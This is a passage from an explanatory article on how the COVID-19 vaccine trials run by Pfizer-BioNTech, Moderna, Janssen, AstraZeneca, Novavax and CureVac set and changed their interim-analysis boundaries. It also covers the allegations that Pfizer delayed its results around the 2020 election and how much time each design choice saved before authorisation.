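The companies stored the swabs because the old plan remained in force until the FDA approved the amendment. If the laboratory had confirmed a 32nd case, the protocol would have required the companies to run the analysis and report the result to the FDA, and securities law might have required them to tell investors. Because the laboratory did not test the swabs, it confirmed no new cases, and the companies avoided violating the protocol.

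On 27 October Bourla said that the trial had not reached 32 cases. This could have been true of confirmed cases even if more participants had already fallen ill, because some swabs had not been tested immediately. By the time of *Science*'s report in November, the companies had not said when the cases accumulated.

The FDA approved the amendment on 3 November, the day of the US presidential election. *Science* reports that the trial also reached 62 cases that day, which is hard to explain if the stored swabs were still untested, unless someone worked out the date later. The laboratory then tested the stored swabs along with new ones. When the data monitoring committee met on Sunday 8 November, there were 94 confirmed cases.

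The next morning, Pfizer (2020) announced an efficacy above 90% but did not say how the 94 cases were split between the vaccine and placebo groups. Sahin and Jansen said they had not received the exact numbers either. With groups of equal size, efficacy above 90% means that at most eight of the cases were in the vaccine group.

### Why the change did not raise the false-positive rate

Removing an interim analysis cannot increase the chance that an ineffective vaccine will cross a success boundary, provided the remaining thresholds stay the same, because the vaccine has one fewer opportunity to cross one.

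The 32-case look could also have stopped a weak vaccine for futility, so removing it lets such a vaccine continue to later looks. This has little effect on the error rate, because ignoring the futility rule at every look raises that rate only from 2.1% to about 2.2%, and removing a success boundary can only reduce it.

This argument would hold even if the companies had seen the results before dropping the look. Blinding mattered because the companies also moved the next look. The old plan had looks at 62 and 92 cases, and the committee analyzed the data at 94. People who could see how the cases split between the vaccine and placebo groups might have waited until a run of placebo cases made the vaccine seem effective. The companies knew only that cases were arriving quickly, which was true regardless of the split.

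The committee could still apply the success rule at 94 cases, because the beta-binomial model gives a posterior probability for any number of cases. The table uses the protocol's prior and its 99.5% threshold for interim analyses.

| Vaccine : placebo cases | Estimated VE | Probability that VE exceeds 30% | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 : 86 | 90.7% | Above 99.9999% | Success |
| 26 : 68 | 61.8% | 99.68% | Success |
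| 27 : 67 | 59.7% | 99.39% | Trial continues |

The success boundary at 94 cases was therefore 26 cases in the vaccine group, at least 18 more than the trial had.

If a vaccine had 30% efficacy, the vaccinated group would have 26 or fewer of the 94 cases about 0.46% of the time. At the planned final analysis of 164 cases, the group would meet the success limit of 53 or fewer about 1.22% of the time. A trial with only these two analyses would therefore pass such a vaccine at most 1.7% of the time, compared with 2.1% under the original plan.

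Storing the swabs could have distorted the result only if it affected the two groups differently. If some samples had deteriorated, the trial would have lost cases, but the people handling the samples had no way to lose more from one group than the other, so the estimate would have been less precise without favouring the vaccine.

### What the change cost

When the companies stopped testing swabs, they took some control of the date of the first interim analysis, which the epidemic would otherwise have determined. The date now depended on when the FDA approved an amendment and how quickly the laboratory could test the stored samples.

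The delay was probably short, but nobody outside the companies can calculate it without the dates of the cases. If a trial records ten cases a day, it takes about six days to go from 32 to 94. The vaccine turned out to be about 95% effective, so it would almost certainly have passed at 32 cases. Under the old plan, the positive result would therefore have come earlier, possibly before the election.

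It would not have brought authorisation forward. The FDA also wanted a median of two months of safety follow-up, and Bourla had explained in an open letter on 16 October that Pfizer could not apply before the third week of November.

The companies gained a more convincing first result and some protection against stopping a useful vaccine because of bad luck. *Science* described the later look as insurance for a vaccine with around 50% efficacy. The protection was small. By my calculation from Pfizer's boundaries, such a vaccine had about an 8% chance of reaching the futility boundary at 32 cases and about a 10% chance at 62.

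The greater harm was to public trust. The companies revealed that they had dropped the 32-case interim analysis in the press release that announced the vaccine's success, six days after the election and two days after news organisations projected Joe Biden as the winner. President Trump accused Pfizer, the FDA and the Democrats of holding back the news. A White House official claimed that Pfizer had either hidden the data or avoided reviewing them on schedule. Press Herald's *Trump rails against medical deep state on timing of Pfizer vaccine news* (2020) reported that there was no evidence that Pfizer had withheld data, and that the company did not have the results until the Sunday after the election.

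### The allegation of deliberate delay

The accusation resurfaced in March 2025, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the drug company GSK had taken a claim about the delay to federal prosecutors in Manhattan. The claim concerned Philip Dormitzer, who helped lead Pfizer's vaccine work before moving to GSK in 2021. According to Fierce Pharma's *GSK tip claiming Pfizer delayed COVID vaccine results during 2020 election*, prosecutors had interviewed at least two people, including a GSK executive who had taken notes on a conversation with Dormitzer.

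The US House Judiciary Committee opened its own inquiry and wrote to Bourla and Dormitzer in May 2025. GSK had told the committee that Dormitzer described a decision by the three most senior people in Pfizer's research division "to deliberately slow down clinical testing" until after the election. He had reportedly said that Bourla did not know. GSK also reported that in November 2024 Dormitzer was upset and asked to move to Canada because he feared an investigation by the new administration. A human resources representative recalled him saying that the timing of the vaccine "wasn't a coincidence".

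Dormitzer and Pfizer deny the allegation. Dormitzer told Reuters that he and his colleagues had done everything they could to obtain authorisation "at the very first possible moment", and that any other interpretation of his comments was wrong, as Aboulenein and Erman reported. Pfizer said that science and the FDA's guidance had driven the process, and called theories to the contrary "simply untrue".

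Dormitzer declined a voluntary interview, and on 30 June 2025 the House Judiciary Committee (2025) subpoenaed him for documents and for a deposition on 22 July. It had not subpoenaed Pfizer itself at that point, according to Grayer's *House committee subpoenas Pfizer executive in probe of alleged Covid vaccine delay*. The committee's chairman, Jim Jordan, wrote that Dormitzer's lawyer had not disputed GSK's main claims. Two weeks after the subpoenas, in a letter to the committee, Dormitzer called the idea that he and his colleagues had tried to prevent Trump's re-election a "false conspiracy theory", according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Pfizer Doctor Tells Congress He Didn't Delay Covid Shot Data* (2025). Reports up to mid-July 2025 mention no finding by the committee and no charges.

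The public evidence for a political motive is second-hand. It consists of GSK's account of what its employees remembered Dormitzer saying four years after the events, and GSK is a competitor of Pfizer. But the allegation is more specific than Trump's original claim. GSK told the committee that Dormitzer had described "slowing down results before disclosure became necessary", not a delay in disclosing finished results.

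That phrase could also describe the storage of the swabs, which the companies had acknowledged in 2020. The disagreement is therefore mainly about why the companies stored them. The FDA's recommendation and the rising number of cases are enough to explain the decision, but they don't rule out a political motive. Blinding doesn't rule one out either, because executives who expected the vaccine to work could have wanted a later announcement without knowing any results.

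Dated records could narrow the question. The dates when participants gave their swabs and when the laboratory stopped and resumed testing would show how long the delay lasted, and the correspondence between the companies and the FDA about the amendment would show who asked for it.

None of this affects the evidence that the vaccine worked. If someone had delayed the first interim analysis for political reasons without knowing how the cases were split between the vaccine and placebo groups, a vaccine with 30% efficacy would still have had at most a 1.7% chance of passing. The final count of 8 cases in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group would be equally strong evidence whatever the reason for the delay.

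## How did the other vaccine trials decide when to stop?

Moderna, AstraZeneca and Novavax planned to test whether their vaccines worked at one or two preset numbers of COVID-19 cases, while Janssen planned to test after each new case. All four trials required the vaccine to show more than 30% efficacy and limited the false-positive rate to 2.5%. A vaccine that crossed a success boundary was judged effective, but the trial would continue because the companies planned to keep following participants. None of the four companies ran its deciding analysis at the number of cases it had originally planned.

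| | Moderna | Janssen | AstraZeneca, US trial | Novavax, UK trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned participants (vaccine : placebo) | 30,000 (1:1) | 60,000, later about 40,000 (1:1) | 30,000 (2:1) | 15,000 (1:1) |
| Null hypothesis | 30% efficacy | 30% efficacy | 30% efficacy | 30% efficacy |
| Target number of cases | 151 | 154 | 150 | 152, later 100 |
| Planned interim analyses | 53 and 106 cases | At least weekly, after minimum data requirements | 75 cases | 66 and 110 cases, later about 50 |
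| Type of boundary | O'Brien-Fleming-type spending function | Sequential probability ratio test | One-sided p below 0.00155, then below 0.0245 | Group sequential |
| Cases at the deciding analysis | 95 | 464 | 141 | 62 |
| Efficacy at that analysis | 94.5% | 66.9% | 79% | 89.3% |
| Later estimate | 94.1% | 56.3% | 74.0% | 89.7% |

Most of the planned figures come from Oloo (2020), *A Comparison of Vaccine Efficacy Elements in Advanced Stage Clinical Trial Protocols*, a summary prepared for CEPI, and Viele (2021), *SARS-COV-2 Vaccine Trials*, a statistician's talk comparing four of the designs. They disagree about AstraZeneca's interim analysis, which Oloo lists at 150 cases and Viele at 75. Viele's figure must be right, because Oloo also reports that the analysis would use a 99.69% confidence interval. That leaves a one-sided error of 0.155%, about what an O'Brien-Fleming-type function allows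 halfway through a trial.

AstraZeneca gave the vaccine to two people for every one who received the placebo. If the vaccine did nothing, two-thirds of the cases would therefore be in the vaccine group, and at 30% efficacy the share would be 58%. At the target of 150 cases, a split of 75 to 75 would have just passed, with an estimated efficacy of 50%, because the vaccine group was twice as large. The published results, which used later data than the figures in AstraZeneca's dispute with its monitoring board, had 73 cases in the vaccine group and 130 in the placebo group.

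Before it had results, Novavax cut its target to 100 cases, with a single interim analysis planned at about 50. It carried out that analysis at 62 cases, 6 in the vaccine group and 56 in the placebo group. The final count was 10 cases in the vaccine group and 96 in the placebo group. The vaccine was so effective that the smaller target did not change the conclusion, but a target that small would have made a trial of a moderately effective vaccine more likely to fail.

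### Moderna's boundaries

Moderna's plan is a standard use of the spending functions described earlier. The company committed to it in *Protocol mRNA-1273-P301, Amendment 3* (2020), which is dated 20 August and was public by the end of September, well before anyone had results. The details below come from Moderna's *Statistical Analysis Plan* (2021).

| Cases | One-sided p-value must be below | Estimated efficacy needed | Chance of success by this point if true efficacy is 60% |
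|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 0.0002 | 74.1% | 4.6% |
| 106 | 0.0073 | 56.5% | 61.5% |
| 151 | 0.0227 | 49.5% | 90.0% |

The third column follows from the second. For n cases and a threshold of z standard errors, the estimated efficacy must be at least

1 − 0.7 × e^(−2z ÷ √n)

Here 0.7 is the relative risk at 30% efficacy, and 2 ÷ √n is approximately the standard error of the logarithm of the relative risk. At 151 cases, the p-value threshold of 0.0227 corresponds to a z of 2.00, so the exponent is −4.00 ÷ 12.3, or −0.33. The required efficacy is 1 − 0.7 × 0.72 ≈ 49.5%.

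Pfizer's rule was easier to pass than Moderna's early in the trial but harder at the final analysis. At 62 cases, Pfizer needed an estimated efficacy of 68%, whereas Moderna needed 74% at 53 cases. At the final analysis, Pfizer needed 52% with 164 cases, and Moderna needed slightly under 50% with only 151. The difference hardly matters for a vaccine with about 94% efficacy, which would have passed Moderna's stricter threshold at 53 cases more than 99.9% of the time.

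Moderna never ran an analysis at 53 cases. On 11 November 2020 Moderna (2020) announced that infections among participants had risen sharply during the previous week, and that it expected the first analysis to include substantially more cases than planned. The data up to 7 November contained 95 cases, or 63% of the target. The statisticians put that fraction into the spending function:

α(0.629) = 2 × [1 − Φ(2.24 ÷ √0.629)] = 0.47%

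No earlier analysis had used any of the allowed false-positive rate, so the p-value threshold was 0.0047. Meeting it required an estimated efficacy of at least about 59%, which meant that at most about 27 of the 95 cases could be in the vaccine group. *Promising Interim Results from Clinical Trial of NIH-Moderna COVID-19 Vaccine* (2020) reported 5 cases in the vaccine group and 90 in the placebo group.

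Recalculating the threshold mattered for controlling the error rate, though it didn't change the result for this vaccine. Moderna could have kept the threshold of 0.0002 planned for 53 cases, which would have been valid but stricter than necessary. Using the 0.0073 planned for 106 cases would have used up the allowed error faster than the plan permitted.

The participants had a median follow-up of only seven weeks by then, and regulators wanted at least two months. Moderna therefore analysed the data again with a cut-off of 21 November. Another 101 cases had occurred in two weeks, bringing the total to 196. There were 11 in the vaccine group and 185 in the placebo group, an efficacy of 94.1% (*Review of Covid-19 vaccine clinical trials* gives the same figures). Moderna called this the primary analysis because the total had passed 151. It treated the results as supplementary, however, because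 the vaccine had already succeeded. The planners had expected the trial to take about ten months to reach 151 cases, but it took less than four.

Moderna planned to test other outcomes in a fixed order, starting only if the main endpoint succeeded. The first was COVID-19 in all participants, including those previously infected, followed by any infection and then severe COVID-19. Each would be tested against an efficacy of 0%, then each against 10%, 20% and 30%, and testing would stop at the first failure. As with Pfizer's two endpoints, the fixed order protects against false claims without dividing the 2.5%. Severe COVID-19 could be tested only after 20 severe cases, and there were 11 at the first analysis.

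Success also made it hard to learn how long protection lasted. In December 2020, after its vaccine was authorised, Moderna began offering it to the placebo group, which gradually ended the comparison. By the end of the blinded period, there were 56 cases in the vaccine group and 769 in the placebo group. From these, *Durability of Protection Against Symptomatic COVID-19* estimates that efficacy peaked at 94.1% about 120 days after the first dose and fell to 89.6% by day 200. The interval around the day-200 estimate is wide, from 41.7% to 98.2%, because few cases occurred so late.

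### Janssen's test after every case

Janssen planned to apply Wald's sequential probability ratio test, described earlier, with an upper limit of 154 cases. If the likelihood ratio had to reach 36, as in the earlier example, the vaccine could pass with no more than:

- 10 of the first 50 cases in the vaccine group (75% efficacy)
- 28 of the first 100 (61%)
- 47 of the first 154 (56%)

A vaccine with 67% efficacy would reach the limit after about 65 cases on average. A result at that point would have been statistically sound but imprecise. With 16 cases in the vaccine group and 49 in the control group, the 95% interval for efficacy runs from about 43% to 81%. There would also have been too few severe cases to analyse.

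Janssen therefore set conditions for starting to test. According to Oloo, half the participants needed at least two months of follow-up, and there had to be at least 20 cases of moderate to severe COVID-19, including 5 severe ones, and at least 6 cases in people aged 60 or over. If more than 154 cases occurred before these conditions were met, Janssen would do a single analysis with the whole 2.5%. The case counts combined both groups, so staff could check them without knowing how the vaccine was doing, and waiting for them could not favour an ineffective vaccine.

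The trial also had to succeed on both of its co-primary endpoints, which were moderate to severe COVID-19 starting at least 14 days after the single injection and the same illness starting at least 28 days after it. Because both had to succeed, each could be tested at the full 2.5% level. If the vaccine's true efficacy were 30% or less on either endpoint, the trial could make a false claim only if that endpoint passed by chance, which happens at most 2.5% of the time. Requiring both also reduces power, since a good vaccine could fail on one endpoint by chance.

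Johnson & Johnson's *ensemble 1 study protocol* explains an amendment that cut the number of participants from 60,000 to about 40,000 because COVID-19 was much more common in the United States than the planners had assumed. They now expected enough cases by the time half the participants had eight weeks of follow-up, or sooner, so the trial was limited by time rather than by the number of participants.

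*Statistical Considerations Underlying a COVID-19 Vaccine Phase 3 design* (2021), a set of slides from Janssen's COVID-19 team, describes another obstacle to continuous testing. Laboratory confirmations arrive in batches, so a test designed to take cases one at a time in practice receives several at once. More cases also accumulate while earlier ones await confirmation.

By the time Janssen had enough follow-up, there were 464 cases on the 14-day endpoint, three times the maximum. Janssen ran a single analysis instead of the sequential test. The vaccine group had 116 cases and the placebo group 348, an efficacy of 66.9%. On the 28-day endpoint, the vaccine group had 66 cases and the placebo group 193, an efficacy of 66.1%.

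With so many cases, a test against 30% efficacy becomes easy to pass. The result would have excluded 30% even if about 170 of the 464 cases had been in the vaccine group, which would have meant an estimated efficacy of only 42%. Janssen also required an estimate of at least 50%, which Oloo lists separately. This requirement was stricter, because it would have allowed at most 154 cases in the vaccine group.

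The final analysis of the same trial found lower efficacy, 56.3% from 14 days and 52.9% from 28 days (Links Medicus, *Final analysis of efficacy and safety of single-dose J&J vaccine*, 2022). By then follow-up was longer and the circulating variants had changed, so the two analyses did not measure quite the same thing.

### The Oxford-AstraZeneca half dose

The first claim of efficacy for the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine came from the UK and Brazilian trials, not the US one. In November 2020 the developers pooled the results and reported 30 cases in the vaccine group and 101 in the control group, an efficacy of 70.4%. Surprisingly, efficacy was higher among people whose first dose was only half the intended size (90.0%) than among those who received two standard doses (62.1%).

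Some UK volunteers accidentally received about half the planned first dose because two methods of measuring the vaccine's concentration disagreed. The investigators gave them a standard second dose and kept them in the trial as a separate group.

According to *Vaccine Development during a Pandemic* (2023), a review by statisticians who had assessed the first four vaccines for European regulators, the developers had specified the pooled test, which covered people with no sign of earlier infection who had received two doses, whatever the size of the doses or the gap between them. But they wrote that plan while the trials were running, and decided shortly before the data cut-off to do only one interim analysis. They had not planned a formal test of the regimen they submitted for approval, which was two standard doses 4 to 12 weeks apart. In the trials the gap ranged from 3 to 23 weeks, partly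 because the second dose was added late and supplies were short.

Each dose group had its own randomly assigned controls, so both efficacy figures came from fair comparisons of vaccine with control. However, participants were not randomised between the two dose regimens. Nobody over 55 received the half dose, and those who received it generally waited longer for their second injection. Either difference could have produced the higher efficacy, as could chance, because the 90% figure was based on only 33 cases, 3 in the vaccine group and 30 in the control group.

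The developers published a larger analysis in February 2021, which can be used to check the original finding. Subtracting the earlier cases from its counts leaves roughly the cases that occurred after the half dose had attracted attention.

| First dose | Cases by November 2020 (vaccine : control) | Efficacy | Cases in the February 2021 analysis | Efficacy | Additional cases | Efficacy from these alone |
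|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 3 : 30 | 90.0% | 10 : 51 | 80.7% | 7 : 21 | 67% |
| Standard | 27 : 71 | 62.1% | 74 : 197 | 63.1% | 47 : 126 | 63% |
| Both | 30 : 101 | 70.4% | 84 : 248 | 66.7% | 54 : 147 | 63% |

The advantage of the half dose almost disappears in the additional cases. This calculation is rough because the later analysis included two more trials, and 28 cases are too few to rule out a real difference. But when people notice a subgroup because it did unusually well, its advantage can be expected to shrink in new data. The lucky dose in the example of a merged trial was similar, since there was no reason to expect its luck to continue.

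The developers came to favour the gap between doses as an explanation. In the February data, two standard doses had an efficacy of 55% when given less than six weeks apart and 81% when given at least 12 weeks apart. This comparison was not randomised either. The US trial, which gave two standard doses four weeks apart, later found an efficacy of 74%, well above what the pooled data suggested for such a short gap. The trials differed in their participants and in how they defined a case, so the US result does not refute the explanation, but it does show that the subgroup figures were weak evidence.

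Later data supported the prespecified part of the analysis. The pooled estimate fell from 70% to 67%, and no later trial gave reason to doubt that the vaccine worked. European regulators authorised two standard doses based on updated data.

### CureVac

CureVac's trial applied the same procedures to a less effective vaccine. It enrolled about 40,000 people in Europe and Latin America and, like Moderna's, tested whether efficacy exceeded 30%. The first interim analysis, in May 2021, led to a recommendation to continue. At the second, in June, the estimated efficacy was 47% based on 134 cases, which did not meet the success criterion. That result would also have missed Moderna's boundaries, which required an estimated efficacy of 56.5% at 106 cases and 49.5% at 151.

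The final analysis covered 228 cases, 83 in the vaccine group and 145 in the placebo group. Based on the counts alone, efficacy would be 43%, but the placebo group had less follow-up time, and adjusting for this raised the estimate to 48.2%. *Viral vector and nucleic acid vaccines against COVID-19* gives the same figure. The confidence interval, widened slightly to account for the interim analyses, ran from 31.0% to 61.4%.

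The vaccine narrowly passed the statistical test in the final analysis, because the whole interval was above 30%, but it failed the FDA's other requirement, an estimate of at least 50%. At around 150 cases the two requirements are nearly the same, which is why Moderna needed an estimate of 49.5%. By 228 cases, an estimate of about 47% was enough to exclude 30%. With enough cases, a trial can show that even a mediocre vaccine is more than 30% effective, and a separate minimum for the estimate prevents that from counting as success.

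According to *Vaccine Development during a Pandemic*, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) asked in November 2020 for the lower end of the confidence interval for efficacy to exceed 20% and preferably 30%, which CureVac's result did, but the World Health Organization wanted an estimate of at least 50%. By the time CureVac had its result, much more effective vaccines were available, and the company withdrew its application in October 2021.

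The trial showed that CureVac's vaccine gave modest protection against the viruses circulating at the time, but it can't separate the possible reasons the vaccine did so much worse than the other two mRNA vaccines. Nearly all the sequenced cases came from newer variants, which were mostly absent from the Pfizer and Moderna trials in 2020. CureVac also used a lower dose (12 micrograms, compared with 30 for Pfizer and 100 for Moderna) and RNA without the chemical modification in the other two.

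### The European assessment

*Vaccine Development during a Pandemic* examines the Pfizer-BioNTech, Moderna, AstraZeneca and Janssen trials together. Most of the statisticians who wrote it belonged to EMA working groups on statistics, but they wrote in a personal capacity. Its main concern is that the data that proved a vaccine effective were usually not the data regulators relied on when they decided to authorise it.

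One proposal is to use separate names for two analyses in a trial. The confirmatory analysis is the one at which the trial first rejects its null hypothesis, whether it was planned as an interim or a final analysis. The decisive analysis is the one regulators use to weigh benefits against risks.

| Vaccine | Confirmatory analysis | Decisive analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Pfizer-BioNTech | 94 cases | 170 cases |
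| Moderna | 95 cases | 196 cases |
| Oxford-AstraZeneca | Pooled interim analysis | Updated pooled analysis |
| Janssen | Single analysis | The same analysis |

The assessors regard everything after the confirmatory analysis as exploratory. Updated results cannot turn a failed trial into a success or cancel a statistical success, although regulators would doubt a success that later results sharply contradicted. The assessors also disliked calling a successful analysis "interim", because the public took the word to mean preliminary or second-rate.

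No confirmatory analysis took place at the number of cases its developer had planned. The assessors seriously considered whether companies had chosen the timing after seeing how the vaccine was performing, or for other internal reasons. They accepted the companies' explanations that cases had arrived too fast to process and that everyone wanted longer follow-up. They concluded that efficacy was so high in all four trials that no plausible bias would have changed the decision to authorise. That conclusion is reasonable, but it depends on how large the effects were, not on whether the trials followed their plans.

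Nobody has solved how to calculate the confidence interval for the updated figures. Moderna's vaccine had already succeeded at 95 cases, and the design had no rule for how wide the interval should be at 196 cases. The product information used an ordinary 95% interval, without correction. The assessors say this is the most common practice, but that the interval may not contain the true efficacy 95% of the time, and they invite statisticians to work on alternatives.

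Estimates from a successful early analysis can also be too high. For example, a vaccine with a true efficacy of 60% would cross Moderna's boundary at 53 cases only 4.6% of the time, and its estimated efficacy would then be at least 74%. Among the trials here, AstraZeneca's US estimate fell from 79% to 74% and the Oxford estimate from 70% to 67%, while Moderna's barely moved and Novavax's rose slightly. When a vaccine crosses the boundary by a wide margin, its estimate is hardly inflated, because it would have crossed even without a lucky result.

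The assessors would have found a borderline result much harder to judge. They say the choice of statistical method could then have been crucial, and that regulators might not accept a Bayesian analysis if it relied on prior information or did not control the false-positive rate for the whole trial. They also regret that the four trials defined COVID-19 differently and began counting cases at different times, which makes their efficacy figures hard to compare. The assessors think the developers could have agreed on a common definition, because they all knew equally little about the disease in early 2020.

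For future trials, they recommend that developers plan updated analyses in the protocol and specify a trigger for each, such as a number of cases, a date or a minimum length of follow-up. Ideally, the confirmatory analysis would already contain everything regulators need. One way to do this is to require a minimum follow-up before any efficacy test, as Janssen did.

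## How much time did each change save?

The two mRNA vaccines received emergency authorisation in the United States about seven and nine months after their first US volunteers were injected. Most of the time saved came from starting phase 3 early and from a severe epidemic that produced cases quickly. The interim analyses did not bring either application forward, because the FDA also wanted two months of follow-up, and both trials had enough cases for their final analysis before they had that much follow-up.

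### From first injection to authorisation

| | Pfizer-BioNTech | Moderna |
|---|---|---|
| First US participant | 4 May 2020 | 16 March 2020 |
| Start of phase 3 | 27 July | 27 July |
| First efficacy result announced | 9 November (94 cases) | 16 November (95 cases) |
| Final or primary result announced | 18 November (170 cases) | 30 November (196 cases) |
| Application to the FDA | 20 November | 30 November |
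| FDA advisory committee | 10 December | 17 December |
| Emergency authorisation | 11 December | 18 December |
| Days from phase 3 start to authorisation | 137 | 144 |
| Days from first participant to authorisation | 221 | 277 |

The largest saving came before phase 3, which began 84 days after the first US injection of Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine and 133 days after the first US injection of Moderna's. The conventional programme in the HPV simulation took 16 months to get from the start of phase 2 to phase 3, including a six-month gap. This comparison overstates the saving, because a course of HPV vaccine lasts about six months, compared with three or four weeks for the mRNA vaccines. But removing the gap alone would have saved about half a year, even without a single protocol.

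High infection rates shortened phase 3. Moderna reached its target number of cases in less than four months instead of ten. Pfizer and BioNTech had assumed that 1.3% of the placebo group would fall ill in a year. The placebo group had 162 cases in 2,222 person-years, or 7.3% a year, more than five times the assumed rate.

Fast enrolment saved about a month. Roll Call reported that Pfizer had enrolled about 30,000 people by the third week of September, or roughly 540 a day. At 250 a day, the rate used in a simulation described below, half the participants in a 30,000-person trial would have joined by day 60 instead of day 28. The FDA's follow-up rule depended on the date when half the participants had joined.

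Regulatory review was also quick. For both vaccines, 27 days passed between the data cut-off for the application and the authorisation, whereas the same simulation allowed 120 days for preparing and reviewing an application. Rolling review, in which the FDA examined data as they arrived, explains part of the three-month difference. An emergency authorisation also requires less evidence than a full licence, and we can't tell from the dates how much time each factor saved.

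Making doses before the trial results were known did not speed up authorisation, but it let vaccination start within days of it. Pfizer and BioNTech expected to make up to 50 million doses in 2020.

These savings can't be added together, because some of the steps ran at the same time. Faster enrolment, for example, would have saved little time if the trial had then waited months for cases.

### The two-month rule

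On 6 October 2020 the FDA published guidance on emergency authorisation of COVID-19 vaccines. The agency asked for a median follow-up of at least two months after the last dose and at least five severe cases of COVID-19 in the placebo group, according to GBH's *FDA Releases Long-Awaited COVID-19 Vaccine Guidance* (2020). BioCentury's *Bourla, FDA leaders say two-month follow-up key to timing for COVID-19 vaccine* (2020) reported that the White House had held up the guidance for weeks.

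Krause and Gruber (2020), who both worked at the FDA's vaccine office, explained the two-month median follow-up rule in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*. At least half of the vaccine recipients must have been followed for two months or more after their last injection, so the other half may have much less follow-up. CBS News' *FDA issues new vaccine guidance that pushes approval past election* described the period as two months after the trials were completed, which would have meant a far longer wait.

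Krause and Gruber gave both safety and efficacy reasons for the two months. Harmful effects that a vaccine could plausibly cause generally begin within six weeks of an injection, so two months leaves time for them to appear and for doctors to evaluate them. On efficacy, protection might come from early antibodies, which peak two to four weeks after vaccination or sooner, and a decline might start to show in the second month. Krause and Gruber regarded two months as the shortest period that could give some confidence that protection was more than very brief.

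The rule was an acknowledged compromise. The FDA generally requires at least six months of safety follow-up for a full licence, and the World Health Organization had proposed three months of efficacy follow-up for its emergency listing. A three-month rule would have delayed the Pfizer-BioNTech application by about a month.

The rule set a minimum length for any trial. Pfizer's two doses were 21 days apart, so even if everyone had joined on 27 July, median follow-up after the second dose could not have reached two months before about 17 October. Each day later that the median participant enrolled moved that date back by a day. Pfizer and BioNTech announced on 18 November that they had reached the milestone, so the median participant must have had a first injection by about 28 August.

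### Did the early looks bring the applications forward?

An application needed both enough cases and enough follow-up, so its earliest date was

application date = the later of (date with enough cases, date with a two-month median)

An early look can only change the first of these dates.

Even without interim analyses in the protocol, Pfizer and BioNTech could have run the same final analysis on 18 November and applied for authorization on 20 November, as they did. The trial had 94 cases at the 4 November data cut-off for its first interim analysis and 170 at the 14 November cut-off for its final analysis. At about 7.6 new cases a day, it would have passed its planned total of 164 around 13 November. On 9 November, Pfizer still expected the safety data to be ready only in the third week of the month.

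Moderna's case count rose from 95 on 7 November to 196 on 21 November. At that pace, it passed the planned 151 cases around 15 November. Median follow-up was about seven weeks on 7 November and reached two months around 19 November, so Moderna also had to wait for follow-up after it had enough cases.

As far as the dates show, the early looks therefore did not make the vaccines available sooner through these two applications, contrary to common belief. Knowing the result early may have helped staff finish the paperwork. But Pfizer tied its application to the safety milestone in its announcement, and it could prepare most of the documents without an efficacy result. Even without the two-month rule, the early looks would have saved only the time between the two data cut-offs, which was 10 days for Pfizer and 14 for Moderna.

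The interim analyses brought the results forward by nine days for Pfizer and 14 for Moderna. They would also have let either company abandon an ineffective vaccine sooner. When the companies wrote their protocols, nobody knew that the epidemic would surge in the autumn.

### What would early looks have gained in a slower epidemic?

The infection rate in the Pfizer-BioNTech trial was only just high enough to make the interim analyses redundant. Given the follow-up time accumulated by 14 November, the trial needed a placebo-group rate of about 7.0% a year to produce 164 cases with a 95% effective vaccine, and the actual rate was 7.3%.

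When two equal groups of n people are under observation and the placebo group falls ill at an annual rate r, the average wait for each new case is

days per case = 365 ÷ [n × r × (2 − VE)]

The trial had efficacy data for 36,621 people, or about 18,300 per group (Oakes, 2020, *VRBPAC to hear of high*). If 1.3% of the placebo group got COVID-19 each year, as the planners had assumed, and the vaccine was 95% effective, the trial would record 18,300 × 0.013 × 1.05, or about 250 cases a year, which is one every 1.46 days.

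The table compares an interim analysis at 62 cases with a single analysis at 164. It assumes that follow-up by 14 November was the same as in the actual trial, that the safety milestone also fell on that date, and that the vaccine passed at 62 cases, as a vaccine with 95% efficacy almost certainly would.

| Placebo-group rate per year | Days per case | 62 cases reached | 164 cases reached | Time gained by the early look |
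|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.3% (actual) | 0.26 | Before 14 November | Before 14 November | None |
| 3.65% | 0.52 | Before 14 November | 25 December | 41 days |
| 1.3% (planners' assumption) | 1.46 | 30 December | 28 May 2021 | 149 days |
| 0.65% | 2.92 | 31 March 2021 | 23 January 2022 | 298 days |

At the case rate the planners expected, the early look would have brought the application forward by about five months. The requirement for five severe cases in the placebo group would have reduced the time saved. The real trial had nine such cases by mid-November, but at the planners' rate it would have had only one or two by then, and would probably have reached 62 cases before the fifth severe one.

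Interim analyses save less time when a vaccine is less effective, because it often fails to meet the success threshold at the first one. He and Yu simulated a vaccine with 60% efficacy and a placebo rate of 1.8% a year. On average, the trial stopped after 7,662 person-years of follow-up, compared with a maximum of 13,020. With 40,000 people under observation, that is about 70 days instead of 119. Their success thresholds differ from Pfizer's, so the 49-day saving is only a guide. The infection rate in the real trial was about four times higher, which would shrink the saving to about 12 days.

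### A simulation of the time to a licence

Berry, Berry and colleagues (2020), in *A cost/benefit analysis of clinical trial designs for COVID-19 vaccine candidates*, simulated trials starting on 1 August 2020 in three versions of the US epidemic. Their traditional trial took 476 days to reach a licence, made up of:

- 120 days to enrol 30,000 people at 250 a day
- 28 days between the two doses
- 28 days for antibodies to develop
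- 180 days of follow-up
- 120 days to prepare and review the application

For a vaccine with 50% efficacy, tested only against a null hypothesis of no effect, shortening the follow-up to the most useful length cut the total time to between 326 and 380 days. A trial with up to six interim analyses, 30 days apart, took between 246 and 306 days. The shorter time in each range is for a faster epidemic.

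In the faster epidemic, much of the time saved came from analysing the data before everyone had enrolled. The first interim analysis took place once 10,000 people had been followed for 30 days. Those people took 40 days to enrol, and adding the later steps gives exactly 246 days. The design with shortened follow-up waited 120 days for all 30,000 people to enrol, which accounts for the entire 80-day difference between the two designs.

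In this simulation, interim analyses saved more time when infections were common, the opposite of the pattern in the table above. The traditional trial lasts a fixed number of days, so in a fast epidemic it keeps running long after it has enough cases. A case-driven trial ends sooner when cases arrive quickly. Interim analyses therefore saved 170 to 230 days compared with the traditional design, but the 2020 trials were already case-driven, so interim analyses could not have saved them that much time.

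Saving a day also mattered much more in the faster epidemic. If people adjusted their behaviour to the level of danger, and 10 million doses a day were available after licensing, the design with interim analyses prevented about 2.9 million more US infections and 23,000 more deaths than the traditional design. If strict controls kept transmission low, it prevented only about 20,000 more infections.

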